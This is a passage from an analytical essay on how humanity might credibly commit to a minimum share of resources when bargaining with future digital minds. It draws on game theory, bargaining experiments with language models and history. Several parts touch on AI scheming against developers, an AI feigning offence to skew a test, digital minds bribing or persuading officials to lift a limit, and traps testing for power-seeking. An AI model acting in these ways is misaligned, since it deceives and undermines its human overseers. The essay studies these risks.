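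Chlaß and Miettinen explain the modest claims partly by reciprocity. In their model, the proposer resents the responder's claim *c* only if it rules out an equal split. In that case, every euro the responder gets feels to the proposer like a loss of *r* euros, so accepting is worth 12 − *c* − *rc* to the proposer. Refusing is worth 2, so the proposer refuses any claim above 10/(1 + *r*). This limit is 10 euros without resentment and 6 euros if *r* is two-thirds, a value that fits the data fairly well.

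Digital minds with the same temperament would reduce the highest limit humans could set and still get a deal. Suppose these minds could get 40 units without a deal, resented any limit above 50, and had an *r* of only a quarter. They would refuse any limit above 52, although purely self-interested minds would accept limits up to 60.

Chlaß and Miettinen's other favoured explanation is that people care about how much choice each side has. By claiming half, a responder restrains the proposer without dictating the result, and both may see this as fairer than a game in which the proposer has nearly all the options. A questionnaire on moral reasoning gave this some support, since students' reliance on arguments about equal rights helped predict how they bargained.

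Commitments outside the laboratory are rarely unbreakable. Chen, Wang and Zong (2023), in *Pre-Commitment in Bargaining with Endogenous Credibility*, let responders choose both a minimum and the penalty they would pay for accepting less. For example, a responder who demands 6 with a penalty of 4 still nets 1 by accepting 5. Fewer than 40% chose a penalty large enough to make their demand fully credible, even though proposers conceded more to those who did. A further treatment, in which responders knew the least that the proposer would accept, gave little support to the idea that the others wanted to leave room for a deal. Responders who disliked inequality were more likely to choose weak penalties.

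Humans could win more with a lower limit they would keep than with a high one they could easily abandon, though officials might feel the same temptation to announce the high one. Using a theoretical model in *Threats and promises in bargaining*, Chung and Wood (2019) also find that whoever commits first does best with a moderate threat, because it gives the other side no reason to make a threat of its own.

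### Would digital minds punish an unfair limit?

Language models are the closest counterparts anyone can test today, whether or not they count as digital minds. Their responses to unfair offers range from accepting all of them to refusing nearly all of them.

In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) told ten frontier models to maximise their own gains and had copies of each model bargain over the price of a single item. In one version, one side made an offer that the other could only accept or refuse, and both knew what the item was worth to each side. Averaged over accepted offers only, GPT-5.1 sellers took 97.3% of the surplus when they made the offer and 0.4% when the buyer did. GPT-5.1 therefore accepted terms that most people would reject in an ultimatum game. With six messages instead of two, its seller shares moved closer together, to 74.5% and 32.6%, but Grok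 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they moved first.

The same models sometimes demanded too much. Erdogan and colleagues also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price they could not revise. When the agents learned everyone's exact values, instead of only their ranking, every model asked for more when selling and nearly all offered less when buying. Many good trades fell through. Claude Opus 5.5 agents realised 94.6% of the possible gains when they knew only the ranking, but 64.1% when they knew the exact values. In the energy example, better information makes a limit safer because only humans commit. That advantage can disappear if the other side also uses what it knows to demand more.

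Other models failed to follow even simple incentives. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, gave twelve smaller open-weight models fixed offers of between 10 and 50 points out of 100. In one version, a model that refused got 40 points, the same as digital minds get without a deal in the running example. Only the one model trained to reason refused almost every offer below 40 and accepted the rest. Another accepted every offer, even 10. Qwen3-32B, one of the larger models, refused offers of up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, although it would have got more by refusing. Its cutoff was roughly the same as people's. In the ordinary version, where refusing paid nothing, two models still refused nearly every offer.

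*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, a 2026 review of earlier experiments, helps to reconcile such findings. It reports that models, like people, tend to reject low offers unless told to act as pure maximisers, though the pattern varies with the model and the prompt. Some models may be stricter than people. In *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025), models watched one player divide 30 points with another and could give up as many as 9 of their own 10 points to wipe out the divider's earnings. They punished unfair splits more often than human participants did, and losing points generally deterred them less. Their rate of punishment jumped even at a split of 16 to 14. But the models were bystanders rather than victims, and they included systems as old as GPT-3.5. The two reasoning models were more sensitive to losing points.

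In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then replayed the games with two language models from 2024 and with programs written to calculate which trade would earn them the most on average. People usually proposed to swap similar numbers of chips. The language models made generous offers, sometimes giving far more chips than they would get in return. The programs made the most demanding offers and were often refused, yet they captured 74–80% of the possible gains, against 54–69% for people and for GPT-4o, the better of the two language models.

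These results do not show that humans should make equally aggressive demands of digital minds. Players in these games could try again after a refusal, which a fixed limit does not allow. Qian and colleagues also never put humans and AI systems in the same game, and the programs refused only trades that would lose them money, so they never rejected an aggressive offer out of anger.

The evidence suggests that a counterpart's response to an unfair limit depends heavily on what it has learned to care about and what it has been told to pursue. Models that follow an order to maximise their gains come closest to the self-interested digital minds of the energy example. A digital mind with goals of its own might ignore such an order. Humans could test how it reacts to lopsided offers before setting a limit, but if it understood the test's purpose, it would have a reason to act more offended than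 it was.

The people who set the limit may also have a distorted sense of what is fair. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 participants divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them AI. In mixed groups, those players earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled human faced one opponent of each kind, their opening offers averaged 3.3 points to the "human" and 2.4 to the "AI". Telling participants that an AI was acting for a person made little difference. Officials might likewise set a limit that seems reasonable to them but that they would find insulting if the other side were human.

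### Numbers, principles and final offers

A limit can be a number, such as 45% of all energy, or a principle, such as leaving every human at least as well off as before AI. Schelling thought principles usually hold better. In his 1956 essay, he observed that a union would struggle to commit to a wage of exactly $2.07½, because nobody could say why it should not take slightly less. If a cost-of-living formula produced that figure, the union could defend it.

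A limit based on a principle, such as keeping humans as well off as they were before AI, can also adapt to events. In Mohseni's model, the share of resources humans need to stay that well off shrinks as AI makes resources more productive. If humans instead committed to a fixed third of resources, they could end up demanding several times what they need and risking an impasse to get it.

But different ideas of fairness lead to different limits. In the running example, dividing all the energy equally gives humans 50 units, while dividing only the surplus equally gives them 40. The students in Chlaß and Miettinen's experiment faced the same choice. Dividing all the money equally would give each player 6 euros. Dividing the gains equally would give the proposer 7 and the responder 5, since the proposer had 2 euros to fall back on. Most responders who could commit chose 6.

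With digital minds, even an equal division is ambiguous. Shulman and Bostrom consider a basic income paid equally to every person. If digital minds could copy themselves quickly and each copy qualified, the payment would soon fall below what a human needs to live. Paying whoever would benefit most would be no better for humans, because the money needed to keep a human alive for one more day might sustain a digital mind for a year. Before humans bind themselves to a principle, they need to work out what they would receive under it if digital minds made many copies of themselves.

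Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether people would accept the same rule among themselves. If humans could duplicate themselves at will, societies would probably stop them from winning elections that way, perhaps by making them share one vote with their duplicates. A limit based on that rule would treat all copyable minds alike, whatever they ran on, and digital minds would have less reason to resent it. But it is harder to agree on whether a principle has been met than to measure a share of energy. The two sides could disagree for years, for example, about whether humans were "as well off as before AI" if they were richer but had lost political influence.

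How humans present a limit may matter as much as what it contains. After a major strike in 1946, General Electric adopted a bargaining method devised by one of its executives, Lemuel Boulware, which became known as Boulwarism. The company studied what its workers wanted and what it thought it could afford, made a single offer it considered fair, and promoted it directly to them. It would change the terms only if the union produced new facts. In 1960 the electrical workers' union went on strike against such an offer and gave in after about three weeks.

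The National Labor Relations Board ruled in 1964 that General Electric had bargained in bad faith, and a federal appeals court upheld the ruling in 1969. The court objected to the company combining a take-it-or-leave-it offer with so much publicity about its firmness that it could no longer change its position, which is very close to the tactic Schelling recommended. The court did not forbid firm offers. In the autumn of 1969, a coalition of unions began a strike against the company that lasted about 100 days.

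A human limit could face the same problem, especially if digital minds gained legal rights to bargain. General Electric may often have offered reasonable terms, but its method left the union almost nothing to negotiate. Humans can avoid that by committing only to a minimum and bargaining in earnest over the rest. In the energy example, a minimum of 40 units could get humans as much on average as a final offer of 50, while still letting digital minds influence the result.

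## Making the limit hard to take back

A minimum of 40 units protects humans only if they would refuse 35. In the energy example, an impasse leaves them with 20, so accepting 35 would look like a gain of 15. The revocation cost, meaning whatever they would lose by backing down, stops them from accepting. Like the house buyer's stake, this loss has to exceed the gain from a deal at the limit. That gain is 20 units for a limit of 40 and 40 units for a limit of 60, so a modest limit is also easier to make firm.

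The buyer's stake is a fixed sum, but many penalties for revoking a commitment grow with the size of the retreat. A government might survive conceding 2 units but fall if it conceded 20. Suppose humans have committed to 60, and each unit they concede does political damage equivalent to losing one more unit. Digital minds could then push them down to 40, where the damage of 20 would leave humans no better off than an impasse. A weak commitment can therefore be worse than none, because humans would get the same energy as under an even split but also suffer the political damage. If each conceded unit did three units of damage, digital minds could push them no lower than 50.

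Dutta (2012), in *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency*, analysed a model in which both sides announce demands and incur a penalty if they back down. In equilibrium the demands are compatible, so neither side incurs the penalty. But raising one side's penalty improves both the best and the worst result that side can expect. In the energy example, Dutta's formula gives humans between 33 and 47 units if each side loses one unit for every unit it concedes. If humans instead lose three units for every unit they concede, the range rises to between 44 and 52.

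### Devices that could hold humans to it

Humans have several ways to create a revocation cost, and each leaves somebody able to remove it.

| Device | What makes retreat costly | Who could still undo it | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators with fixed instructions | They have no authority to accept less | Whoever instructed them | Negotiators keep going home for consultations |
| Statute or constitutional clause | Accepting less is illegal until the law changes | Legislatures, voters, courts | Repeal bills, new exemptions, breaches that nobody prosecutes |
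| Public pledge | Voters punish leaders who give way | The public, by changing its mind | Leaders stop mentioning the figure or ask for secret talks |
| Forfeit owed to a third party | Humans must pay if they accept less | The third party, by waiving the debt | The third party starts talking to the other side |
| Reputation in other negotiations | Later counterparts will expect concessions too | Anyone who can make the case look unique | Officials describe the case as exceptional |
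| Automatic mechanism | Giving way means rebuilding something | Whoever can bypass or reprogram it | Emergency overrides become routine |

Schelling illustrated fixed instructions with a buyer's agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and cannot lawfully meet again for several months. The seller gains nothing by arguing with an agent who cannot offer more. But Schelling also noted that negotiators may care more about reaching an agreement than about its terms, and such negotiators will look for ways around their instructions. Humans would do better to send negotiators whose careers depended on keeping the limit. Insurance companies have a similar stake in holding firm after car accidents. They can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because backing down would hurt them in later cases.

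A public pledge works only if people can see both the opening demand and the final terms, so a counterpart that has no public to pledge to may insist on secrecy. If both sides make pledges, they risk a standoff. A negotiator can also stake its reputation on holding firm, but only if those it will bargain with later can see whether it concedes. A union that bargains with many employers can say that conceding to one would weaken its position with the others, while a company with a single plant can't make that argument. Humans would have the union's advantage if they dealt with many digital minds separately, but not if they negotiated a single settlement with all of them. They could still stake their reputation on later talks with the same counterpart, unless the settlement shifted power so far that later talks hardly mattered.

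Physical obstacles work without an audience or an enforcer. Fileva (2012), reviewing Schelling's collection in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, retells an example Schelling took from ancient Greece. When the Persians had trapped Xenophon's army against a ravine, Xenophon argued that his soldiers should welcome the ravine because it would teach them that only victory could save them. The time lock on a bank vault protects staff in a similar way, because no threat can make them open the door early. Humans could build an electricity grid whose lines to data centres could not carry more than 60 of the 100 units. Conceding more would take years of construction, and nobody could waive the delay. The protection would be much weaker if digital minds designed or ran the grid.

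### How commitments leak

The other side can often loosen a commitment without anyone openly breaking it, sometimes by paying off whoever would collect the penalty. The third party to the house buyer's bet gets nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer, say, $200 to cancel the bet and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise. The third party takes the $200, and the buyer loses his advantage. Schelling explained that such a forfeit only transfers money between people, so if everyone involved can bargain together, they will find a way to avoid triggering it.

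One defence is to bet with many people, because it is hard to negotiate with them all. This would work less well against a digital mind that could write to thousands of people at once and draft each a contract that took effect when enough others had signed. Schelling also imagined specialised firms that would buy such claims and whose business would depend on never renegotiating them, which might work better. A penalty that destroyed something instead of enriching someone would leave no creditor to buy off, but humans would need a mechanism they could not switch off at the last moment.

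Digital minds could use the same approach on officials. If humans have committed to 60 units and digital minds want them to accept 50, digital minds would gain 10 units from the change. They could split one unit among the few dozen people whose votes would release humanity from its limit, and keep the other nine. Those people would become very rich, while humans as a whole would lose nine units.

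A party can also get around a commitment by widening the agenda until nobody can tell whether the limit was kept. A union that has sworn to win a certain wage can settle for less if the employer offers fringe benefits that nobody can convert into a wage. Humans might similarly keep their 60 units of energy but give digital minds extra votes, or pay them more for medicines. Schelling observed that negotiators can protect themselves by having authority over only a few subjects. If they may discuss only tariffs on cheese and cars, the other side cannot easily use a threat about some other tariff. But a narrow agenda blocks useful trades, because some measures can pass only in a package that offers something to everyone. If a digital mind could draft hundreds of plausible packages, it would be harder to tell which were useful trades and which were ways to evade a commitment.

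An opponent can also undermine a commitment by reinterpreting its wording, a tactic Schelling called casuistry. If a union has demanded that pay follow "productivity", the employer can argue that a lower figure satisfies one of the word's several meanings. The members then can't tell whether their leaders have kept their word, and leaders who already want to concede will welcome the excuse. Limits based on principles are especially vulnerable to this. A digital mind able to search every law and speech on the subject would probably find a convenient reading. Humans could make that harder by publishing the principle with a method of calculation and a worked example.

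### Persuading the people who would object

Public pledges and statutes depend on people who would object to a retreat. If digital minds could persuade those people to accept one, they could escape the limit without paying anyone or reinterpreting its terms.

Current AI systems are very good at persuading people in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), language models and human experts tried to change people's views on British policy issues through text conversations. On a 100-point scale, the models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions and had chosen the issues, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a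 separate test where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7.

The models' advantage seems to come from how much they write. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers restricted them to human message lengths and writing speeds, the models made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against an AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Humans could reduce the advantage by capping how much a digital mind may write during negotiations, though it might still argue as well as a champion debater.

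The effect also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This fading would not protect a limit that voters could lift in a single referendum, because the limit would stay lifted after the persuasion wore off. Requiring a second vote a year later would help more, but digital minds could repeat their campaign.

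A field experiment suggests that covert persuasion by chatbots is much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups, one of which used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, that group's opinions had shifted by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation shifted opinions by 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise argues that the large effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world.

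This is more reassuring for limits that rest on broad public support than for those that a few officials could lift. A voter can close the chat window, but negotiators have to listen to the other side as part of their job, and legislators deciding whether to release humanity from its limit could hardly refuse to hear the case for doing so.

Knowing what a speaker wants helps people resist persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people that a chatbot was trying to persuade them made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues tested. In a negotiation, a digital mind's motives would be obvious from the start. However, *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) reports that people argue back less when they think they are talking to an AI, and that it persuades them more as a result. All the participants were talking to a language model, but some believed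 it was a person. In pilot studies, many people described an AI's position as fixed, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. If human negotiators made the same assumption, a digital mind could get some of the benefit of a commitment without making one. But Tomaino's topics included mild questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, and none of these studies tested people who were trying to keep a commitment.

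### Whether humanity can bind itself at all

Fileva contrasts Schelling's idea of commitment with that of the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought people had an interest in keeping a commitment only if a strong power would punish them for breaking it. There is no such power above humanity. A legislature can repeal its own laws, and the people who adopt a constitution can amend it.

One can argue that collective self-binding is not true precommitment. Ulysses could not free himself because the ropes, and the crew who tied them, were outside his control. Humanity has no outside party to enforce its limits, except perhaps a digital mind, which would have its own interests. On this view, a limit humanity sets for itself is only a present decision that later humans may or may not respect. If it holds, it is because some humans have bound others, which is close to the objection that changed Elster's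 mind about constitutions.

The reply is that commitment does not require an outside authority. Fileva points out that, for Schelling, the purpose of commitment is to change what others expect, and people can do that by giving up control over their own actions. Someone can prove that she won't read a letter by burning it, and an army can prevent its own retreat by burning the bridges behind it. A commitment also does not have to be permanent. The American negotiators in Schelling's essay could rely on a law that Congress was free to repeal, because Congress would not meet again in time to do so.

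The reply shows that collective commitment is possible, but its strength depends on how long the negotiation lasts. A law that takes a year to repeal is nearly unbreakable in a month of trade talks, but in a dispute with digital minds that lasts for decades, it would only delay a concession. Constitutional clauses and physical obstacles last longer, but they give earlier generations more say over later ones.

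Even for one person, it isn't obvious that an earlier decision should override a later one. Fileva recounts Schelling's example of a woman who asks in advance not to be given anaesthetic during childbirth, begs for it during labour and is grateful afterwards that nobody gave it to her. Schelling denied that her gratitude settles which of her wishes was the real one.

A more practical problem is that countries that can each supply what digital minds need may undercut one another. A treaty might not stop them. Suppose ten countries agree to accept no less than 60 units in total, six each, and to penalize any country that makes a separate deal. Digital minds could offer one country 10 units to defect, saving themselves 50. The other nine would have to enforce the penalties, and digital minds could compensate the defector for its losses. The treaty therefore needs the signatures of whoever controls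 what digital minds can't get elsewhere, while other signatories add legitimacy but little leverage.

Division among humans also gives them a way to bind one another. One country can hold a deposit that another loses if it breaks its commitment, or sit on the court that judges whether it has. Each country then has an outsider to enforce its commitment, though that outsider can be bribed.

### What happened when Italy froze ransoms

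Bans on paying ransom are a real-world attempt to gain leverage by removing the power to concede. If kidnappers know that a family can't pay, they have less reason to take anyone. Schelling's 1956 essay mentions an extreme version, which he called perhaps impractical, in which a victim's friends and relatives would be confined as soon as a kidnapping occurred so that nobody could demand money from them.

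Italy adopted a milder version in 1991, after more than two decades of kidnappings by the Calabrian mafia (the 'Ndrangheta) and other groups. Under *Decreto Legge 15 gennaio 1991 n. 8*, in the text published by the Corte Suprema di Cassazione, judges had to freeze the property of the victim, the victim's spouse and any relatives who lived with them. Anyone who bought ransom insurance could go to prison for one to three years.

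The consolidated text also contains several exceptions. Close relatives who pay a ransom escape punishment. Judges may let a family use frozen assets for personal or business reasons, and prosecutors may arrange "controlled" ransom payments to gather evidence or catch the kidnappers. Each exception is easy to defend, but together they gave kidnappers reason to hope that somebody would pay.

Barbieri and Mete (2021), in *Kidnappings by the 'Ndrangheta*, compiled a database of kidnappings and found that the decline had begun well before the law. Kidnappings averaged 46 a year from 1974 to 1984 and about ten a year from 1985 to 1994, and then largely ceased. Barbieri and Mete consider the law by itself a weak explanation and give more weight to political pressure and tougher law enforcement, including an operation at Luino in which armed forces killed a whole gang before it could carry out a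 planned abduction. They also think ransom payments very probably continued after 1991, some of them from secret state funds, and that officials stayed in contact with the gangs while publicly ruling out such contact.

The kidnapping of Cesare Casella, which began in 1988 and lasted 743 days, shows how hard it was for the state to act as one party. After his family paid a billion lire, the kidnappers demanded more. A magistrate then froze the relatives' bank accounts, which individual magistrates could already choose to do. One police unit advised paying a second instalment, but the magistrate planned an ambush with a rival force instead. The ambush led to one kidnapper's capture, and Casella escaped on his own a month later.

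The law mostly bound families and left the state with ways to pay. A human limit would be similar if it banned private deals with digital minds but left governments free to make secret ones.

Pressure to loosen the law soon followed. In 1992 a judge in Reggio Calabria referred the clause on how long a freeze could last to Italy's constitutional court. Martelli (1997) argued in *Abrogazione dell'articolo 1 del decreto-legge 15 gennaio 1991, n. 8*, a Senate bill to repeal the freeze, that freezing assets had only made captivity longer and more painful. Another Senate bill would have let judges decide whether to freeze assets. In one Senate document, supporters credited the law with deterring kidnappers and warned against dismantling it because of a few recent cases. The freeze was still in the official text in 2009, but payments could continue while the law was in force, so formal repeal was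 not the main weakness.

Wider research gives such policies some support. *Ransom Kidnapping* (2019), a survey, concludes that limiting a family's ability to pay makes kidnapping less frequent, but warns that it may affect deaths and the length of captivity. *Understanding Ransom Kidnappings and Their Duration* covers every ransom kidnapping in Sardinia from 1960 to 2010 and finds that deterrence policies had mixed effects on how long kidnappings lasted. In Barbieri and Mete's national figures, average captivity fell from 99 days in the 1980s to 74 in the 1990s, which is hard to reconcile with Martelli's complaint, though many other things also changed.

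A ransom ban can do good even when it doesn't save a particular victim, because it may discourage future kidnappings. Humans could hope for a similar benefit if they expected to bargain with digital minds many times. But if a single settlement permanently divided resources, refusing a bad offer would have to be justified by its results in that one negotiation.

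## Making the limit visible and believed

Italian kidnappers had good reason to doubt that ransoms would really stop, and digital minds could have the same doubt about a human limit, even if humans meant to keep it. If humans bind themselves to accept no less than 55 units of energy, digital minds are left with 45, which is 5 more than they would get without a deal. But if they think humans are still free to concede, they will hold out for the 60 units that an even split would give them. If they are wrong, the talks fail and they get 40. Settling for 45 is therefore better for them only if they are more than 75% sure that the limit is real.

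If humans really have bound themselves but digital minds are only 70% sure of it, humans end up with 20 units, compared with the 40 they would have got with no limit. Digital minds need less confidence to respect a lower limit, because they give up less by doing so. If the limit is 50 units, they should give way once they are more than 50% sure, and if it is 45 units, once they are more than 25% sure.

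A limit is also easier to believe if everyone could tell when humans had broken it. Schelling gives an example from 1950, when the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan said it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. It had not first decided how much each country would get, so nobody could have checked whether it had raised or lowered the amounts, and the announcement was not very convincing. Humans who reserved 55% of "available energy" would have the same problem unless they published a way to measure the total.

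### When the other side's view is slightly blurred

The seller in Schelling's house sale sees the buyer's bet and cannot mistake it. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even a slight chance of error in the second party's information can eliminate the advantage of committing first.

To see why, suppose humans lose 2 units by binding themselves, perhaps because they have to rebuild the electricity grid. Each cell lists the humans' result first.

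| | Digital minds settle for 45 | Digital minds insist on 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans bind themselves | 53 / 45 | 18 / 40 |
| Humans do not | 55 / 45 | 40 / 60 |

If digital minds could see perfectly whether humans had bound themselves, humans would do so and get 53 units instead of 40. Now suppose digital minds rely on a report that is right 99% of the time. If they were certain that humans had bound themselves, they would dismiss any contrary report as a mistake and settle for 45. But then humans could skip the binding and save 2 units. Digital minds can foresee this, so they can't be certain. If each side has to follow a fixed plan, the only stable result is that humans don't bind themselves, while digital minds ignore the report and insist on 60.

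Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on the parties using fixed plans. If they may randomise, there is always another equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side would want to change alone) close to the result with perfect information. In the energy example, humans would bind themselves 99.7% of the time. A report that they had not would be wrong three times out of four, and digital minds would settle for 45 units after about 86% of such reports. Humans would average almost 53 units. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that a similar result holds for nearly all games of this type, including those with many players.

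Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with students in Berlin, using a game with the same structure. First movers hid their choice inside an envelope, then drew a numbered chip that determined whether the message on the outside would be true. With a 1% error rate, 13 of the 20 first movers committed in the first round and 19 in the fifth. With a 10% error rate, the number rose from 7 to 14. In a longer session with 10% errors, 9 of 11 first movers committed in each of the last three rounds. Second movers who got a message of commitment went against it in only 16 of 212 cases, so the caution of inexperienced first movers was a bigger obstacle than second movers' disbelief. Humans with a single chance to set a limit would be as inexperienced as first movers in the first round.

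Accurate information can cause the same problem if obtaining it takes money or effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the second party must spend even a little to look, the equilibrium outcome is the same as if it could not look at all. Digital minds that were sure of the limit would not spend anything to check it, and humans who expected no check would not bind themselves. The value of commitment returns in that model if the players are not perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that commitment can also keep its full value among rational players if the second party can choose how much to spend on accuracy.

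The students mostly took messages at face value, but digital minds that reasoned more strictly might not. Humans could rely less on being taken at face value by making the limit very easy to inspect. They could also choose a limit they would want anyway. Bagwell's problem arises because humans who expect the other side to give way would rather skip the limit and save the 2 units. If the limit also stopped later officials from giving too much away, and humans valued that at more than 2 units, they would have no reason to skip it, and digital minds could work that out.

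### A counterpart that reads the small print

Some digital minds might be able to check a limit themselves. If they understood human law, politics and incentives better than humans do, they could tell a real limit from two imitations. One is a bluff, where humans announce a limit of 55 but remain free to concede. The other is a limit with a hidden exit, such as an emergency clause that lets ministers increase the supply to data centres, with political damage to humans equivalent to 10 units. The table shows what humans would get, leaving aside the cost of setting up the limit.

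| | Digital minds cannot check and believe the claim | Digital minds cannot check and doubt it | Digital minds can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real limit of 55 | 55 | 20 | 55 |
| Bluff | 55 | 40 | 40 |
| Limit with a hidden exit | 55 | 30 | 30 |
| No limit | 40 | 40 | 40 |

When digital minds can't check whether a limit is real, a real limit gains humans no more than a bluff, and does far worse if the digital minds doubt it. When they can check, a real limit is the only option that beats having no limit. Bluffing then gains nothing and would probably make later claims harder to believe. A limit with a hidden exit does even worse, as does any commitment too weak to hold, because the digital minds insist on 60 and humans accept 40, then lose 10 for backing down.

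So humans who bind themselves honestly can benefit from a perceptive counterpart. Schelling made the related point that threats of mutual destruction cannot deter an adversary too unintelligent to understand them. But perceptiveness works against people who sincerely intend to hold out but would give in under pressure. Schelling described a buyer who feels firmly resolved not to go above his price, but who may not know what he would do if the seller held out. A digital mind that could predict human behaviour better than humans can might see that such a resolve would collapse after a month of power cuts, and so treat it as a bluff even though nobody had lied.

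A hidden emergency clause could save humans from an impasse if they have misjudged what digital minds could get without a deal, but a counterpart that reads every statute would find the clause and bargain with it in mind from the start. Humans may also leave exits by accident, in an old treaty or in a court's power to suspend a law. They would do well to publish a draft of the commitment early and reward anyone who finds a way around it, as software companies pay for reports of security flaws. The digital minds they expect to bargain with would have reason to keep their best discoveries to themselves, so humans would need other searchers, possibly AI systems with no stake in the outcome.

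All this assumes that a digital mind can check whether a limit is real, and that ability might be uneven. It could read a constitution or calculate what a power line can carry, but whether voters will punish a minister two years from now depends on events that haven't happened yet. It might also confidently but wrongly predict that the humans will give in, which would lead to the same impasse as if it had never checked. This is another reason to prefer a limit based on physical equipment and published rules to one that depends on public anger.

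### Would humans hand over the rest?

A limit settles what humans keep. Before digital minds accept it, they also have to believe humans' promise to deliver the rest. Schelling showed how hard it can be to make a promise believable, using the example of a kidnapper who has lost his nerve. The kidnapper would like to free his victim, and the victim would gladly promise not to identify him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

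Suppose that humans who broke their word would leave digital minds with nothing, and that digital minds put the chance of delivery at *q*. The highest limit they would accept is then

100 − 40/*q*

If digital minds fully trust humans to deliver, this comes to 60 units. If they think there is an 80% chance that humans will deliver, it drops to 50. If they think the chance is two-thirds, it drops to 40, which is what humans would have got from an even split without binding themselves to anything.

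The usual way to overcome such doubts is to offer more. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), which concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers, recommends this up to a point but warns that an implausibly generous offer would itself look suspicious. But humans who have committed to a limit can't offer more than it allows. If they commit to 55 and digital minds trust them only 80%, no offer within the limit is good enough. Humans who plan to bind themselves therefore need to have earned more trust than humans who don't.

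Current AI systems have good reasons to distrust offers from humans. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, by Lukas Finnveden, points out that humans control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, and routinely test its behaviour in invented scenarios. If a company offered an AI money for evidence that its goals conflicted with the company's, the AI might suspect that the offer was an experiment and that it would never receive the money after giving up the evidence. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds that an AI often can't tell its developer from a customer impersonating the developer, and that no law protects AIs from fraud. Humans also have an advantage in negotiations by default, because they remember what the AI revealed after the AI has forgotten it.

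A digital mind powerful enough to bargain over a nation's energy would probably have its own sources of information, but these would include the record of how humans had treated earlier systems. Even an AI that depended on humans for its information need not doubt everything. If humans controlled all that it saw, its decisions would hardly matter, so it might as well assume that the world is roughly as it appears and ask whether this offer would be harder for humans to fake than to honour. An AI that worked on AI research could make a fair estimate. For now it would often conclude that faking the offer is easier, since developers can already give models some false beliefs by training them on invented documents.

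### Rules for when humans tell the truth

Finnveden proposed that AI companies decide in advance when they will be honest. They would not deceive AIs in situations where a real deal could be valuable, such as one that paid for evidence of misalignment or for safety work. They would also reserve a string of characters for statements that AIs could always trust. And they would compensate AIs that acted against their own interests by helping humans, particularly if humans had misled them. An AI that expected compensation could act on an offer without first deciding whether it was real.

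Forethought turned these ideas into a policy that a company could adopt. The company would promise never to lie intentionally between a pair of "honesty tags", train its models to recognise the tags, and block customers from typing them. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would report publicly each quarter. Some experiments need a model that doesn't know about the policy, and the company would promise not to deceive such models with offers of cooperation. It would also keep a copy of every model it deployed, so that it could compensate the model later. The main exception covers models that must behave safely whatever anyone types. The company could test these on false statements between the tags, but only after training them not to trust the tags.

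An AI has to believe that the company really adopted the policy, but a company able to fake an offer could also fake a policy. Forethought hopes that years of public discussion would leave a record that advanced models could distinguish from a forgery. Finnveden considered using cryptography instead, so that an AI would trust only someone who could prove they held a secret key. He knew of no scheme that a language model could check without an external tool, and humans could tamper with the tool.

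Forethought's draft was written in a few days and is meant as a starting point. It raises the concern that a company would come to regret a strict commitment, and that breaking it would do special damage in the one area where the company was trying to build trust. On compensation, the draft therefore includes only a statement of intent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to think and behave, is similarly cautious. It states a hope to help Claude "trust us when it counts", but says of a future in which AIs receive appropriate care: "We cannot promise this future to Claude."

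Honesty would also rule out some experiments. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* (2026) warns that many methods of training and evaluating AIs would disappear if humans never lied to them. The proposed rules are narrower. Finnveden, for instance, would still let companies set traps to see whether an AI would seize power, because these look nothing like a negotiation. But humans who want to know how digital minds react to lopsided offers, so that they can set their limit sensibly, could not use fake offers under these rules. They could still run the tests if they made real offers and paid what they promised.

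A company can make such rules only for itself. Dividing energy or votes would require commitments from governments, and a developer's record of keeping promises to its own models would be weak evidence that a parliament would keep a bargain it disliked.

### Trustees, contracts and the right to sue

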